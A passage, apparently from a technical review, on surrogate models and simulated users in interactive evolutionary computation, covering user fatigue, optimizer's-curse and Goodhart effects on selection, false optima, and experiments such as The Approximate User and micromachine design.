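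Disagreement between models is different from uncertainty about which picture the user will choose. Suppose ten models each predict the user's choice in two pairs of pictures. For the first pair, all ten give each picture a 50 per cent chance. For the second, five give the left picture a 95 per cent chance and the other five give it 5 per cent. The average is 50 per cent for both pairs, but only the second is worth showing to the user. All ten models predict no preference in the first pair, so the user's choice there would be close to random.

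In *Co-evolving Fitness Predictors for Accelerating and Reducing Evaluations*, Schmidt and Lipson (2006) applied evolved fitness predictors to pen-stroke drawings and needed fewer than ten prompts to the user. They considered the predictors extremely effective at modelling the user's preference. But that preference had no known formula, so the predictions could not be checked against a correct answer as they can on OneMax. Ten prompts may also involve more than ten comparisons, depending on what the user has to do at each one.

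The most informative pair is not always a good one to show. The models' predictions tend to differ most for candidates unlike any the user has judged, and the search may never return to that part of the space. The user may also dislike both candidates and see no sign of progress. A practical program therefore has to mix informative pairs with candidates the user is likely to enjoy.

The same problem arises when a program shows a few candidates from a large population. Quiroz, Louis and colleagues studied how the choice of which candidates to show affects a search in which the user picks a favourite only once every several generations. On OneMax, their technique needed a tenth as many user evaluations as a standard interactive genetic algorithm with a small population.

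### When the model takes over

Model management determines when the surrogate evaluates candidates, when the user does, and when the program retrains the model. The Approximate User follows a fixed schedule of 25 generations of search between screens. Other systems have used the model to evaluate a fixed share of each generation, often half. That share doesn't change with the model's accuracy or the user's fatigue.

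Researchers have also tried an adaptive scheme, using the dress-design task with 4,096 possible dresses. It estimates the user's fatigue in generation *t* as:

*F* = 1 − e^(−*t* · *v* · β · *S*)

Here *v* is the time the user spends judging, β is the share of candidates the user judges, and *S* is how similar the candidates are to one another. The fatigue estimate starts near 0 and approaches 1 as the session goes on. The estimate is a plausible guess, but the scheme does not compare it with any measure of how tired people are. It treats a user who spends longer on each screen as more tired, while Pallez and colleagues suggested that spending less time may be a sign of boredom.

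The scheme also tracks the model's error, *E*, which is the average gap between its scores and the user's. The surrogate starts judging as soon as the error falls below one threshold or the fatigue estimate reaches another, ε. Either condition is enough, so a tired user can hand over to an inaccurate model. If the user is not yet tired, the surrogate's share of each generation is:

ρ = e^(−(*E* / *f*) · (ε − *F*))

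In this formula, *f* is the highest possible score. The share rises as the model becomes more accurate or the user becomes more tired, but less gradually than the formula suggests. For example, if the model's error is 20 per cent of the maximum score, the fatigue threshold is 0.8 and the current estimate is 0.3, the share is 90 per cent. In a population of eight, the surrogate then scores seven dresses and the user scores one. If the error doubles, the user still scores only two.

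The program's method of choosing which dresses the user still judges is more persuasive. It groups the rated dresses into clusters and trains a separate neural network on each. Gong and colleagues also describe using several surrogates that each cover part of the search space, to make them simpler and more accurate. In the dress program, the surrogates score the new dresses closest to the rated ones, and the user judges those that are less similar. This puts the user's effort where the predictions are least reliable, and it reduces distribution shift, the difference between the candidates a model was trained on and those it has to score.

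Once the fatigue estimate reaches its threshold, the surrogates score every dress, the program stops retraining them, and the population grows. The scheme assumes that the user's taste is stable, so it cannot detect a later change. It also loses the user's corrections just as the larger population makes the search more likely to select dresses that the surrogates overrate.

A surrogate weakens the user's control, even if the program retrains it after every choice. Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2023), in *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity*, identify the loss of immediate control as the main drawback of running several generations on a model of the designer. In Dawkins's program, clicking a drawing filled the next screen with its offspring. With a surrogate, the click changes a model that then guides many generations of search, so the next screen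 may look nothing like the drawing the user clicked.

Sfikas and colleagues' system uses the user's choices directly to guide the search. It arranges apartment layouts on a map by two measurable properties, such as how close their walls are to right angles. The user picks one of four layouts, and the program moves a small window on the map to that choice and breeds only from layouts inside the window. The next four come from the same window, so they resemble the chosen layout in those two properties. The program doesn't need to learn the user's taste, but its designer has to choose properties that matter to the user.

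Sfikas and colleagues also point out that a surrogate can overfit or underfit the user's latest preferences. Giving older choices less weight is one way to adjust how closely it fits them. If each screen counts half as much as the one after it, the latest screen has as much influence as all the earlier ones combined, and one careless click can redirect the search. If each screen counts 90 per cent as much as the next, the latest of 20 screens has 11 per cent of the total weight. A user who has changed their mind would have to show the new preference on six or seven screens before the new choices outweighed the old ones.

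## What theory says about the number of judgments and the errors of heavy search

The number of judgments a surrogate model needs depends on how many different tastes it must distinguish. A comparison has two possible answers, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ tastes. If the program knows nothing about how the candidates are related, a person might rank *n* of them in any of *n*! orders, and finding the right order takes at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons. That is 62 for a screen of 20 candidates and 525 for 100 candidates.

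A search needs good candidates more than a full ranking. But if the candidates are unrelated, finding the best one still takes a full knockout tournament, which is 4,095 comparisons for the 4,096 dresses.

### Tastes with a known shape

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how much a program gains from knowing how the candidates are related. They place each candidate at a known point in a space of *d* dimensions. The person has an ideal point somewhere in the same space and prefers whichever candidate is closer to it. Each comparison therefore shows whether the ideal point lies on one side or the other of the boundary halfway between the two candidates.

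This rules out nearly all rankings. In two dimensions, only about 12 million of the roughly 10¹⁵⁸ rankings of 100 candidates are possible, so the minimum number of comparisons falls from 525 to 24. The minimum is 35 in three dimensions, 45 in four and about 100 in ten.

A program has to choose its comparisons carefully to get close to the minimum. Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm adds candidates one at a time and skips every comparison whose answer follows from earlier ones. It can skip more as the region that could contain the ideal point shrinks. The average number of comparisons grows in proportion to *d* log *n*, and in simulations with 100 candidates it was never more than twice the minimum. By contrast, for 100 candidates in two dimensions, 500 pairs chosen at random from the possible 4,950 have at most a 1 per cent chance of settling the ranking.

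These figures are for a person who never makes a mistake. Jamieson and Nowak point out that someone who misjudges a pair may give the same wrong answer when asked again, so repeating the question doesn't help. Their error-tolerant version compares both candidates with others that may rank between them and takes a vote. They tested it on existing human judgments of how similar 100 sounds were, ranking the sounds by their similarity to a given one. It needed roughly 700 comparisons per ranking in two dimensions, about 30 times the error-free minimum, and still disagreed with the human data on 31 per cent of pairs. Even a two-dimensional map built from all the similarity data disagreed on 23 per cent, so more comparisons would have removed only part of the error.

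A few dozen judgments can therefore be enough if the user is fairly consistent and their taste depends on only three or four features the program already measures. They can't be enough for an open space such as Sims's picture equations, which can keep growing and so have no fixed number of dimensions. What a user likes about a picture may also not match anything in its equation, and extra comparisons won't make up for a feature that matters to the user but that the program doesn't measure.

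### Picking the best of *N*

Once trained, a surrogate can score as many candidates as the computer can produce. Suppose it scores *N* random candidates and picks the one with the highest predicted score, *S*. Let *T* be the true score, meaning how much the person would like the candidate after examining it. Scale both scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume that they are jointly normal with correlation *r*. Then:

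*T* = *rS* + √(1 − *r*²) · *E*

Here *E* is everything about the person's liking that the surrogate misses. It is independent of *S*, so picking the highest *S* leaves the average of *E* at zero. The winner's expected true score is therefore *r* times the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws. For a surrogate with a correlation of 0.7, this gives the following results in standard deviations:

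| Candidates scored | Winner's predicted score | Winner's expected true score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.40 | 1.46 |

As the search grows, the predictions become more exaggerated, but the winner keeps getting better. However, more search only weakly compensates for inaccurate predictions. With a correlation of 0.3 between predicted and true scores, the best of a million candidates has an expected true score of 1.46, slightly worse than the 1.54 a consistent person would get by choosing a favourite from ten.

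Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the same shortfall in business decisions. The forum page *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are each worth exactly zero and the estimates are unbiased, with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect its value to fall 0.85 short of the estimate.

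In a correction to their own article, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. In interactive evolution, the true values tend to get closer together because candidates become more alike over the generations. If the surrogate's errors stay the same size while the spread of true scores shrinks to a third, a correlation of 0.7 between predicted and true scores drops to 0.31.

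The correlation also drops among the candidates the surrogate rates highest. With normal scores and an overall correlation of 0.7, it is about 0.29 within the top 1 per cent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with normal errors this correlation eventually falls to zero, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign because the expected true score still keeps rising. They show that this holds even if the errors depend on the true scores, provided the two are jointly normal and the true scores vary more than the errors.

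### Rare large errors

The reassuring results above depend on normally distributed errors almost never being very large. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 has a quirk that adds ten standard deviations to its predicted score and nothing to its true score. The overall correlation falls only from 0.700 to 0.697, so a test on a few hundred random candidates would probably miss the problem. Among 1,000 candidates, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one has the quirk, and this chance lowers the winner's expected true score from 2.27 to 2.05. Among a million candidates, about 100 have the quirk, and one of them is almost certain to win, with an expected true score of about 1.75, which is lower than in the search of only 1,000.

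In this example, the results would eventually recover with a still larger search, because the quirk always adds the same amount and the search could find better and better candidates that have it. Heavy-tailed errors can prevent this recovery. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if large errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve, so a larger search keeps finding larger errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes a program that accepts only candidates with predicted scores above a threshold. It proves that if the errors are independent of the true scores and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true score of accepted candidates returns to the average for unselected candidates as the threshold rises. If the errors have a light enough tail and the true scores have no upper limit, the expected true score instead rises without limit.

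A person's liking probably has an upper limit, at least on a five-point scale, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse a similar case. They spread true scores evenly between 0 and 1 and add errors that follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. In one calculation, the errors' standard deviation was only 1/256 of the true scores', which makes the overall correlation 0.99999. Even so, stricter selection raised the expected true score only up to a point, after which the score fell sharply to the average for unselected candidates. They derive a rough rule from such cases for how selective a program can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9, it should keep at least the top 49 per cent of candidates, and keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

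The rule would be far too strict if errors were normally distributed, and nobody knows how the errors of a surrogate trained on a few dozen judgments are distributed. The model's design gives some indication. A model that copies the nearest rating can't overrate a candidate by more than the length of the rating scale, whereas a weighted sum of features has no such limit.

Even without heavy tails, errors can undo much of the gain if their size depends on the true score. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is exact for very good and very bad candidates but noisy for mediocre ones. True scores are standard normal, and candidates between −1 and 1 get a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Among candidates with predicted scores above 3, the mediocre outnumber the excellent by about 37 to 1, so raising the threshold from 1 to 3 lowers the expected true score from about 0.74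 to 0.34. The expected true score never rises above 1, the top of the mediocre range, however high the threshold is.

This kind of surrogate seems quite possible in interactive evolution. People may easily recognise the best and worst candidates on a screen but rate the rest carelessly, so the model's least reliable data would be on the mediocre ones. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some kind of dependence also explains the overoptimization others have measured in reward models, since the scores of the two models they tested looked mostly light-tailed.

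### Repeated generations and false optima

So far the candidates have been random draws from a fixed population. An evolutionary search instead breeds from the candidates with the highest predicted scores, so each generation moves further from the ones the person judged, causing distribution shift.

For example, suppose that a person likes thicker eyebrows up to a thickness of 6 and then likes them less, with a true score of 36 − (*x* − 6)² for thickness *x*. The first screens show only whole-number thicknesses from 0 to 5. A straight line fitted to these six scores has a correlation of 0.98 with them and rises by 7 points for each unit of thickness. If the search follows the line to a thickness of 10, the line predicts a score of 73. The true score is 20, the same as for a thickness of 2.

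Here the model has no peak. A more flexible model can have a peak in the wrong place. Jin calls this a false optimum in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, meaning a best point of the model that is not a best point of the true function. In *A framework for evolutionary optimization with approximate fitness functions*, Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) found that searches converge on the wrong solution when the model has false optima. They studied engineering problems such as turbine blades, where one true evaluation can take hours of computing.

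A related patent, Honda Research Institute Europe's *Approximate fitness functions*, describes such tests in detail. One used the Ackley function, a standard test problem that has many local minima and its global minimum at (0, 0). The researchers trained a small neural network on 600 points from an earlier search of the two-dimensional version. The network had a false minimum near (1, −4), and a new search converged there. Adding 150 random points to the training data solved the problem. In 12 dimensions, adding 450 random points to 1,000 existing ones did not, even though the network fitted its training data well.

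A surrogate model's errors carry over from one generation to the next, unlike a person's random mistakes. If the model overrates a face for its eyebrows, it will also overrate every descendant that inherits them, so selection will spread those eyebrows through the population.

The user's taste can also shift in response to what the program shows. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation program whose user gradually comes to want whatever they have already seen. They scored 100,000 versions of the program with a measure that underestimated this effect. The measure's correlation with the user's real satisfaction was 0.8, but the version it rated highest produced a satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They consider the simulation only suggestive. A surrogate that keeps filling the screen with one style could affect its user in a similar way.

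One partial defence is to reduce the less reliable predictions by more. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler and a similar paper a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate towards the average. If all predictions are equally reliable, this corrects the exaggeration but leaves the same candidate in first place. When reliability varies, the ranking can change. For example, a predicted score of 3 that keeps 80 per cent of its value becomes 2.4, which beats a score of 4 from an unfamiliar region that keeps 40 per cent and becomes 1.6. But the program has to identify the unfamiliar regions, and a model can be wrong about that too.

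### Re-evaluation by a tired person

Jin and colleagues' remedy is to keep using the true function for some candidates in each generation, or for all candidates in some generations. In the patent's tests on the 12-dimensional Ackley function, each generation had 12 candidates. When the program chose at random which ones to re-evaluate, it had to re-evaluate at least nine for the search to converge properly. When it instead re-evaluated those with the highest predicted scores and retrained the network on the results, two per generation were enough for it to report the fitness of its best candidate correctly, and about six were enough to find a good solution.

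If a person supplies the true fitness values, six judgments per generation would use up a budget of 200 to 400 ratings in 33 to 66 generations, only twice as many as the person could manage without a surrogate. Re-evaluating half of a 20,000-evaluation search would take 10,000 judgments, or nearly 14 hours at five seconds each. A search for something a person likes may need less checking, since the Ackley function is designed to be misleading and a person's target is usually a region of the search space.

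Even a few judgments can be very valuable if the person makes them well. Suppose a surrogate with a correlation of 0.7 scores 1,000 candidates under the normal assumptions, and the person sees its top 15. A perfectly consistent person who picks the best of these gets an expected true score of about 3.1, compared with 2.3 for the surrogate's first choice. Without the person, the surrogate would have to score about 100,000 candidates to reach 3.1. But if the person is so tired that they click at random, the expected score is the average of the 15, about 1.8, which is worse than the surrogate's first choice.

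Fatigue also undermines the rule for when to request a person's judgment. The patent's method re-evaluates more generations when the model's recent scores have been further from the true ones. When the true scores are a person's ratings, this gap includes the person's inconsistency. If someone's ratings of the same face typically vary by half a point, even a perfect model will appear to be wrong by about that much. As the person tires and the ratings become more erratic or drift, the gap widens and the program requests more judgments. The dress-design scheme does the opposite and eventually stops requesting them, which also ends the checks that could reveal a false optimum.

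## Experiments with simulated users

In many tests of interactive evolution, researchers replace the human evaluator with a simulated user, a program that scores candidates with a hidden formula and turns the scores into ratings or clicks. The search method receives only these ratings or clicks, as it would from a person.

The main advantage of simulated users is that they make experiments repeatable. Takagi (2008), in *New Types of IEC Applications and Latest Research on Reducing User Fatigue*, points out that researchers cannot repeat a test with people many times or under the same conditions, which is a particular problem when developing ways to reduce fatigue. Someone who has just evolved one face starts the next session with more practice and less energy. Researchers can restart a simulated user from the same point hundreds of times, so they can test two search methods on exactly the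 same user. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) argues that simulation may be the only way to run reproducible experiments on interactive systems.

A formula also supplies a correct answer. If the target is a square, anyone can measure how far a result is from it, whereas nobody can measure how far a dress bred by a person is from the best possible dress.

A formula rates candidates more precisely than a person does, so Takagi makes the simulated user's ratings coarse and relative. The program divides the range between the worst and best candidates on the screen into five equal bands and rates each candidate from 1 to 5 by its band. If the true scores on the first screen run from 20 to 70, a candidate with a score of 65 gets a 5. If the scores on a later screen run from 60 to 90, the same candidate gets a 1.

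This reproduces the moving scale that makes early and late ratings hard to combine. Takagi describes a correction in which the program shows one candidate in two successive generations. If its rating falls from 3 to 2, the program adds 1 to every rating in the second generation. The correction is rough because the size of a step on the scale can also change, from 10 points to 6 in the example above. The errors build up with each generation, but Takagi reports that a surrogate model still learned better from the corrected ratings than from the raw ones.

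### A user whose target is a square

Hornby and Bongard used a simulated user to test The Approximate User, their system that runs 25 generations of search on a model of the user between screens. Like Llorà and colleagues' program, the system stores choices as arrows from winners to losers. It draws an arrow from each marked design to each unmarked one on the same screen, and also follows chains of arrows to infer further preferences.

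Suppose a user marks designs A and B and leaves C and D unmarked. C returns on the next screen, where the user marks C and E and leaves F and G unmarked. These choices give eight direct preferences. Because A and B were preferred to C, and C to F and G, we can infer four more preferences, for A and B over F and G. The seven designs therefore yield 12 comparisons.

The comparator trains on all 12. The fitness predictor needs scores, so the program first sorts the designs in the graph into layers. Every design that has never lost goes into the top layer. The program then removes those designs and repeats the step with the rest. In the example, A, B and E form the top layer, C and D the second, and F and G the third. E gets the same score as A and B, although it has beaten only F and G, which C also beat. The comparator doesn't need an assumption about how E compares with A, and it has more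 examples to learn from. Either difference could help explain why the comparator did better in the experiment, which did not test them separately.

The simulated user scored drawings made of connected lines, four for a square and three for an equilateral triangle. For the square, its formula multiplies three scores between 0 and 1: how nearly the two ends meet, how equal the sides are, and how close the corners are to right angles. A rectangle scores (short side / long side)², so one twice as long as it is wide scores 0.25.

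The simulated user asked for random drawings until one scored above 0.25. From then on it marked the best drawing on each screen, along with up to two others that scored within 10 per cent of it. If no drawing on a screen beat the previous best, the simulated user asked for another screen, and after several failures it went back a step.

Hornby and Bongard ran 250 trials for each combination of method, target and grid size. The basic method used no model, and the marked drawings became the parents of the next screen. The table shows the results for the square target with 15 drawings on the screen. Each cell gives the share of runs that reached the score, followed by the average number of rounds of selection they took.

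| Share of the maximum score | Basic method | Fitness predictor | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% (32.3) | 87.6% (31.0) | 96.8% (16.4) |
| 90% | 72.8% (46.5) | 80.8% (35.6) | 96.8% (19.3) |
| 95% | 44.0% (62.7) | 70.4% (42.8) | 96.4% (23.0) |
| 99% | 2.8% (68.6) | 45.6% (46.3) | 83.6% (24.9) |

The paper's main claim, a 15-fold gain in reliability, is based on near-perfect squares. A rectangle scores 99 per cent only if its short sides are at least 99.5 per cent as long as its long ones. On a drawing ten centimetres wide, that is a difference of half a millimetre, which few people would notice in a small picture on a crowded screen. At 80 per cent, where the short sides are about 89 per cent as long as the long ones, the fitness predictor was no more reliable than the basic method. The comparator kept more of its advantage at 80 per cent, which it reached slightly more often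 than the basic method and in half as many rounds.

The averages cover only successful runs. At 99 per cent, the basic method succeeded in 7 of its 250 runs, and its average of 68.5714 rounds is 480 divided by 7. The fitness predictor's average also falls from 46.3 rounds at 99 per cent to 41.6 at 100 per cent. A run cannot reach the harder target sooner, so the 100 per cent average must leave out some of the slower runs. Excluding failed runs makes the less reliable method look faster than it is.

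The triangle allows a fairer comparison of speed because every run of all three methods reached 95 per cent of the maximum. The basic method took 19.5 rounds on average, the fitness predictor 6.9 and the comparator 6.2. On this easier task, both models made the search about three times as fast, with little difference between them.

### One pick from nine

In *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, Quiroz, Louis and colleagues tested a simpler surrogate with a simpler simulated user. The candidates were strings of 100 bits, and the user always preferred the string with the most ones, as in the OneMax problem. The program kept a population of 100 strings and showed the user nine of them. After the user picked one, the program gave every other string a fitness of 100 minus the number of bits that differed from the chosen string.

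Like other distance-based models, this surrogate cannot rate anything above what the user has already chosen. If the pick has 60 ones, the perfect string differs from it in 40 places and gets a fitness of 60, less than a near copy of the pick. The search progresses only if some near copies happen to have a few more ones and the user picks one of them next time.

After 20 picks, the best string had 70 ones on average, compared with about 50 in a random string. An ordinary interactive genetic algorithm with a population of ten did equally well, but the user had to rate all ten strings in each of 20 generations. Quiroz and colleagues report a tenfold saving because they count each pick as one evaluation, which gives 20 evaluations against 200. But a person would have to look at nine strings before each pick, or 180 in all, only 10 per cent fewer than 200. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative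 AI* (2025) recommends weighing what a user gains from an interaction against the effort it takes. Here the saving depends almost entirely on how much of that effort is spent looking at strings rather than deciding.

Letting the surrogate run longer between picks improved the result. With five generations per pick, the best strings had 76 or 77 ones, depending on how the program chose what to show. Going from 5 generations to 20 added at most two more ones, although the program then scored some 40,000 strings in a session. In an earlier simulation by the same group, however, the fitness estimates became noisier as the user judged less often, as Quiroz, Louis and colleagues recall in *Interactive Genetic Algorithms for User Interface Layouts*.

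The best way to choose which strings to show also depended on how many generations passed between the user's picks. When the user picked in every generation, showing the nine strings with the highest estimated fitness worked best. With 10 or 20 generations between picks, those nine had become too similar, and a random or deliberately varied selection worked better.

Asking the user for more information could make the results worse. In another version, the user picked both the best and the worst string, and the program rewarded similarity to the best and difference from the worst. This helped slightly with one generation per pick, but with 20 it lowered the result from 75–79 ones to about 70. A likely reason is that the two rewards cancel wherever the best and worst strings have the same bit, so selection does nothing to preserve that bit. After many generations without a pick, the strings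 on the screen agree in most places, including many where they have the right bit.

### Users who make mistakes

Quiroz and colleagues also made their simulated user less accurate by adding a random error to each count of ones before the user picked. When the error had a standard deviation of 2 and the user picked every five generations, the result fell from 77 ones to 72 if the program showed a varied selection, and from 76 to 67 if it showed the top nine. A varied selection gives the user a better chance to undo a bad pick. With a standard deviation of 5, all the methods finished with about 60 to 65 ones, and longer searches between picks no longer helped. The number of ones in random 100-bit strings also has a standard deviation of 5, so these errors were as large as the differences between candidates at the start.

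A second study, *A Framework for Search and Application Agnostic Interactive Optimization* (Powers, Pell and Bongard, 2020), found much less tolerance for mistakes. It connected 13 search methods to simulated users who only said which of two candidates was better. The program placed each new candidate in a tree by comparing it with candidates already there, moving right if it won and left if it lost. The candidate's final position determined its fitness. The study tested the methods on 24 standard mathematical functions, with 120 runs of 5,000 candidates for each combination.

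When the comparisons were always correct, 12 of the 13 methods did at least as well as they did with direct access to the function. When 5 per cent of the answers were wrong, 34 per cent of the combinations of method and function did significantly worse. Even a perfectly balanced tree of 5,000 candidates has about 12 levels, and a candidate that needs 12 correct answers has a 54 per cent chance of getting them all. The program never revisits a wrong answer. Quiroz and colleagues' user, by contrast, makes a new pick on each screen, which replaces the previous one.

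Powers and colleagues' simulated user also made harsher errors than a person probably would. It was as likely to misjudge a pair when one candidate was excellent and the other terrible as when the two were nearly equal, and they acknowledge that people probably make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. Quiroz and colleagues' random errors, by contrast, mostly change the outcome when two strings are close. The number of comparisons is another obstacle, since placing 5,000 candidates in such a tree takes more than 50,000 comparisons, or about 75 hours at five seconds each.

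### Guiding a robot around a wall

In 2013 Bongard and Hornby tried a user model on a problem that already had a fitness function. *Rapid Human-Computer Interactive Conceptual Design of Mobile and Manipulative Robot Systems* (Hornby and Bongard, 2015) summarises that experiment and describes a follow-up. A simulated four-legged robot had to reach a target on the far side of a wall. The fitness function favoured robots whose light sensor readings were close to those at the target, so the search tended to get stuck on robots that walked up to the wall and stopped. Someone watching could see the problem and favour robots that headed for the end of the wall. In the 2013 experiment, the fitness function and the user model together reached a solution faster than either did alone.

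The follow-up tested whether two users could help more than one. Each simulated user chose between two robots once a minute, up to about 30 times. It preferred the robot that was further to the right halfway through the walk. A single user got a robot around the wall in 53 of 300 runs, or 18 per cent. Two users with the same preference succeeded in 29 per cent of runs, and two with opposite preferences in only 8 per cent, although the robot could get past the wall on either side.

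Hornby and Bongard conclude that two users do better together than separately. Their figures support this only if both arrangements have the same computing time. If two people each ran their own search with an 18 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 32 per cent. That is slightly better than the 29 per cent for two users sharing a search, but takes twice as much computing.

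### What these users leave out

In both the drawing and the robot experiments, the surrogate model received almost exactly the information it needed. The model's features in The Approximate User include the length of each side relative to the average and the angles between the sides, which the simulated user's formula also scores, although Hornby and Bongard stress that the model and the formula work from different features. The only other quantity in the formula, the gap between the two ends, can be calculated from those lengths and angles. The robot's user model used six sensor readings taken halfway through the walk, which is when the simulated user compared the robots' positions. A human user breeding pictures, however, may care about a resemblance or a mood that no feature in the program captures.

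The simulated users also had unlimited patience. The basic method's successful runs took more than 60 rounds on average to reach 95 per cent of a perfect square, several times the 10 to 20 generations that Takagi gives as the limit for people. Even the comparator took 23 rounds on average. A fairer test would stop every method after 20 screens and compare the best drawing each had produced.

None of these simulated users changed its target. Hornby and Bongard state that their robot study excludes users who make errors or change their minds. Quiroz and colleagues compare their user to someone who wants a navy-blue dress that reaches below the knee, and accept that this is a special case. They do not regard a change of mind as a fault, because people use interactive evolution partly to find out what they want. When success is measured by closeness to a fixed target, any such discovery counts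 as a failure.

These omissions could change which method performs best. The comparator learns from preferences the program infers, and one careless click can produce several wrong ones. In the example with seven designs, if the user marked C by mistake on the second screen, the program would record that C beats F and G, and then infer that A and B do too. The simulated user never made such a mistake, so the experiment cannot show how much of the comparator's lead would remain with a tired person.

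We learn more from a failure with a simulated user than from a success. If a method cannot find the target for a simulated user that does not tire, rates accurately and has simple preferences, it will probably also fail for a person with the same goal. A success shows only that a surrogate can learn a preference under favorable conditions. Researchers could easily program a simulated user whose error rate rises or whose rating scale drifts during the session, but making it realistic would require measurements of how quickly people's ratings deteriorate, which are largely missing.

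### Language models as simulated users

Language models can simulate users without a formula for their taste. Given a description of a person and a task, a model can generate written feedback on a result. Researchers have used this approach mainly to test search engines and AI assistants. *ReCoVR* (2026), a paper on video searches that the user refines over several turns, describes simulated users as standard where large studies with people are impractical.

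A simulated user that can talk may still have a fixed target. In one common test of video search, the program asks a question at each turn and the simulated user answers from the correct video, so its target is as exact as that of the user whose target was a square. *ReCoVR* also gives an example with a real person, who moved the correct video from 11th place to third and then to first in three turns. One successful search is weak evidence of how closely a simulator matches people in general.

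Recordings of real users are a limited check on simulated users, including those in interactive evolution. A recording shows which of 15 drawings a person picked, but a different search method would have produced 15 other drawings, and the recording does not show which of those the person would have chosen. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem for AI agents that produce documents and other files. It therefore requires the simulated user to keep the person's intentions and constraints while responding to whatever the new agent has made, rather than repeat the original replies.

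The paper compares simulated and real sessions at three levels: whether they rank the agents in the same order, whether simulated users as a group resemble real ones, and whether each simulated session resembles the real one it came from. The ranking matters most for choosing between a comparator and a fitness predictor. A simulator could get individual clicks wrong and still show correctly which method works better, provided its errors did not favour one of them. In the animat experiment, the vision-language model matched people's overall results better than their individual choices, which suggests that a simulator can do well at one level and badly at another.

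The surrogate and the simulated user may also make the same mistakes if both are based on the same language model, or on language models with similar training. The surrogate would then appear to predict the user well, partly because both overrate the same candidates.

Language models do not get tired either. A researcher can tell one to act like a bored user on the 15th screen, but its behaviour will reflect how people write about boredom, which may differ from how bored users click.

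## Experiments with human users

Real people contradict themselves and change their minds, so experiments with them test much of what simulated users leave out. These experiments take a lot of time to run, and most of the ones below had no more than 16 participants. Researchers usually measured how many clicks a model saved or how people felt about the session. They rarely measured how much further a search could progress using a person's judgments with a model's help.

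### Correcting the model's scores

A micromachine is a mechanical device small enough to fit on a chip. One common part is a weight that vibrates on folded legs, and an ordinary evolutionary search can optimise the part's measurable properties. But engineers also reject designs for reasons that are hard to put into a fitness function, so Kamalian, Zhang and Takagi (2005) had a person supervise the search. The program ranks designs by measured performance, and every few generations the user can promote a design, demote it or leave it at the default, "neutral". In a test with 13 users, this method produced significantly better designs than a fully automatic search.

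*Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, from the same group, adds a predictor that selects a score for each design in advance, so the user only has to correct the wrong scores. The predictor consists of the four fuzzy rules mentioned earlier, each of which demotes designs for one fault: legs that are too stiff, beams that meet at too sharp an angle, legs that are too close together, or beams that are too short. The rules are fuzzy because a design can have a fault to some degree. No rule promotes designs, but this matters little because users promoted only about 8 per cent of them.

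The researchers tuned the rules on 927 designs that one of them had scored. Six people then did nine runs with the predictor and judged about 142 designs per run. The predictor's score matched the user's final score 77 per cent of the time. Users changed an average of 32 scores per run, compared with the 62 they would have had to change if every design had started at "neutral". The researchers equate this with a 51 per cent reduction in human effort, averaged over the runs. The reduction averaged 60 per cent in the six runs by people with micromachine experience and 35 per cent in the other three.

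"Effort" here means clicks, and users still had to look at every design. If looking at a design takes five seconds and changing its score takes one, the predictor shortens a run by only 4 per cent, from 12.9 minutes to 12.4.

An ordinary evolutionary run may need 20,000 evaluations, roughly a hundred times as many as the 200 to 400 ratings a user can give in a session. Even if the effort per rating really were halved, the user could give only 400 to 800. The automatic search between the user's reviews closes much more of this gap, but it relies on a fitness function that engineers have already written, and most uses of interactive evolution don't have one.

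The predictor may also have influenced the scores it was meant to predict. Its accuracy was 73 per cent on the scores it was tuned on and higher on the users' scores. The researchers suspect that some users trusted the preselected score and changed it only when they strongly disagreed.

Such deference would inflate the reported saving, because there was no control run without the predictor. The researchers counted every "promote" or "demote" at the end of a run as a click the user would otherwise have made. If the predictor demotes a design that the user would have left at neutral, this counts as an error when the user corrects it, but as a saved click when the user doesn't. A score left in place is also weak evidence that the user agrees with it, since the user may not have examined the design.

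The researchers also trained standard machine-learning classifiers on the same 927 designs. These classifiers used the raw lengths, widths and angles of the beams, while the fuzzy rules used features that the researchers had noticed users reacting to. The table compares the four main classifiers on 347 further designs, scored the same way as the training set, and on the designs from the nine user runs.

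| Method | Accuracy in validation | Accuracy on user runs | Clicks saved on user runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "neutral" | 66.8% | 55.8% | 0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 72.9% | 63.6% | 18.8% |
| Decision tree | 70.7% | 63.8% | 19.5% |
| Boosted decision trees | 74.2% | 67.8% | 30.2% |
| Support vector machine | 74.7% | 65.5% | 23.9% |
| Four fuzzy rules | not tested | 77% | 51% |

The researchers conclude that the classifiers did well in validation but less well with users, because people scored designs so differently. One user left 67 per cent of designs at neutral in a run, and another left 33 per cent. But the validation result is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always chose "neutral" would have been right two-thirds of the time. All four classifiers beat that baseline by a wider margin in the user runs than in validation.

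The comparison with the fuzzy rules is also biased against the classifiers. Users could see the fuzzy rules' prediction when they gave their scores, so any tendency to follow it would have raised the rules' measured accuracy and probably lowered the classifiers'.

### Putting ratings on one scale

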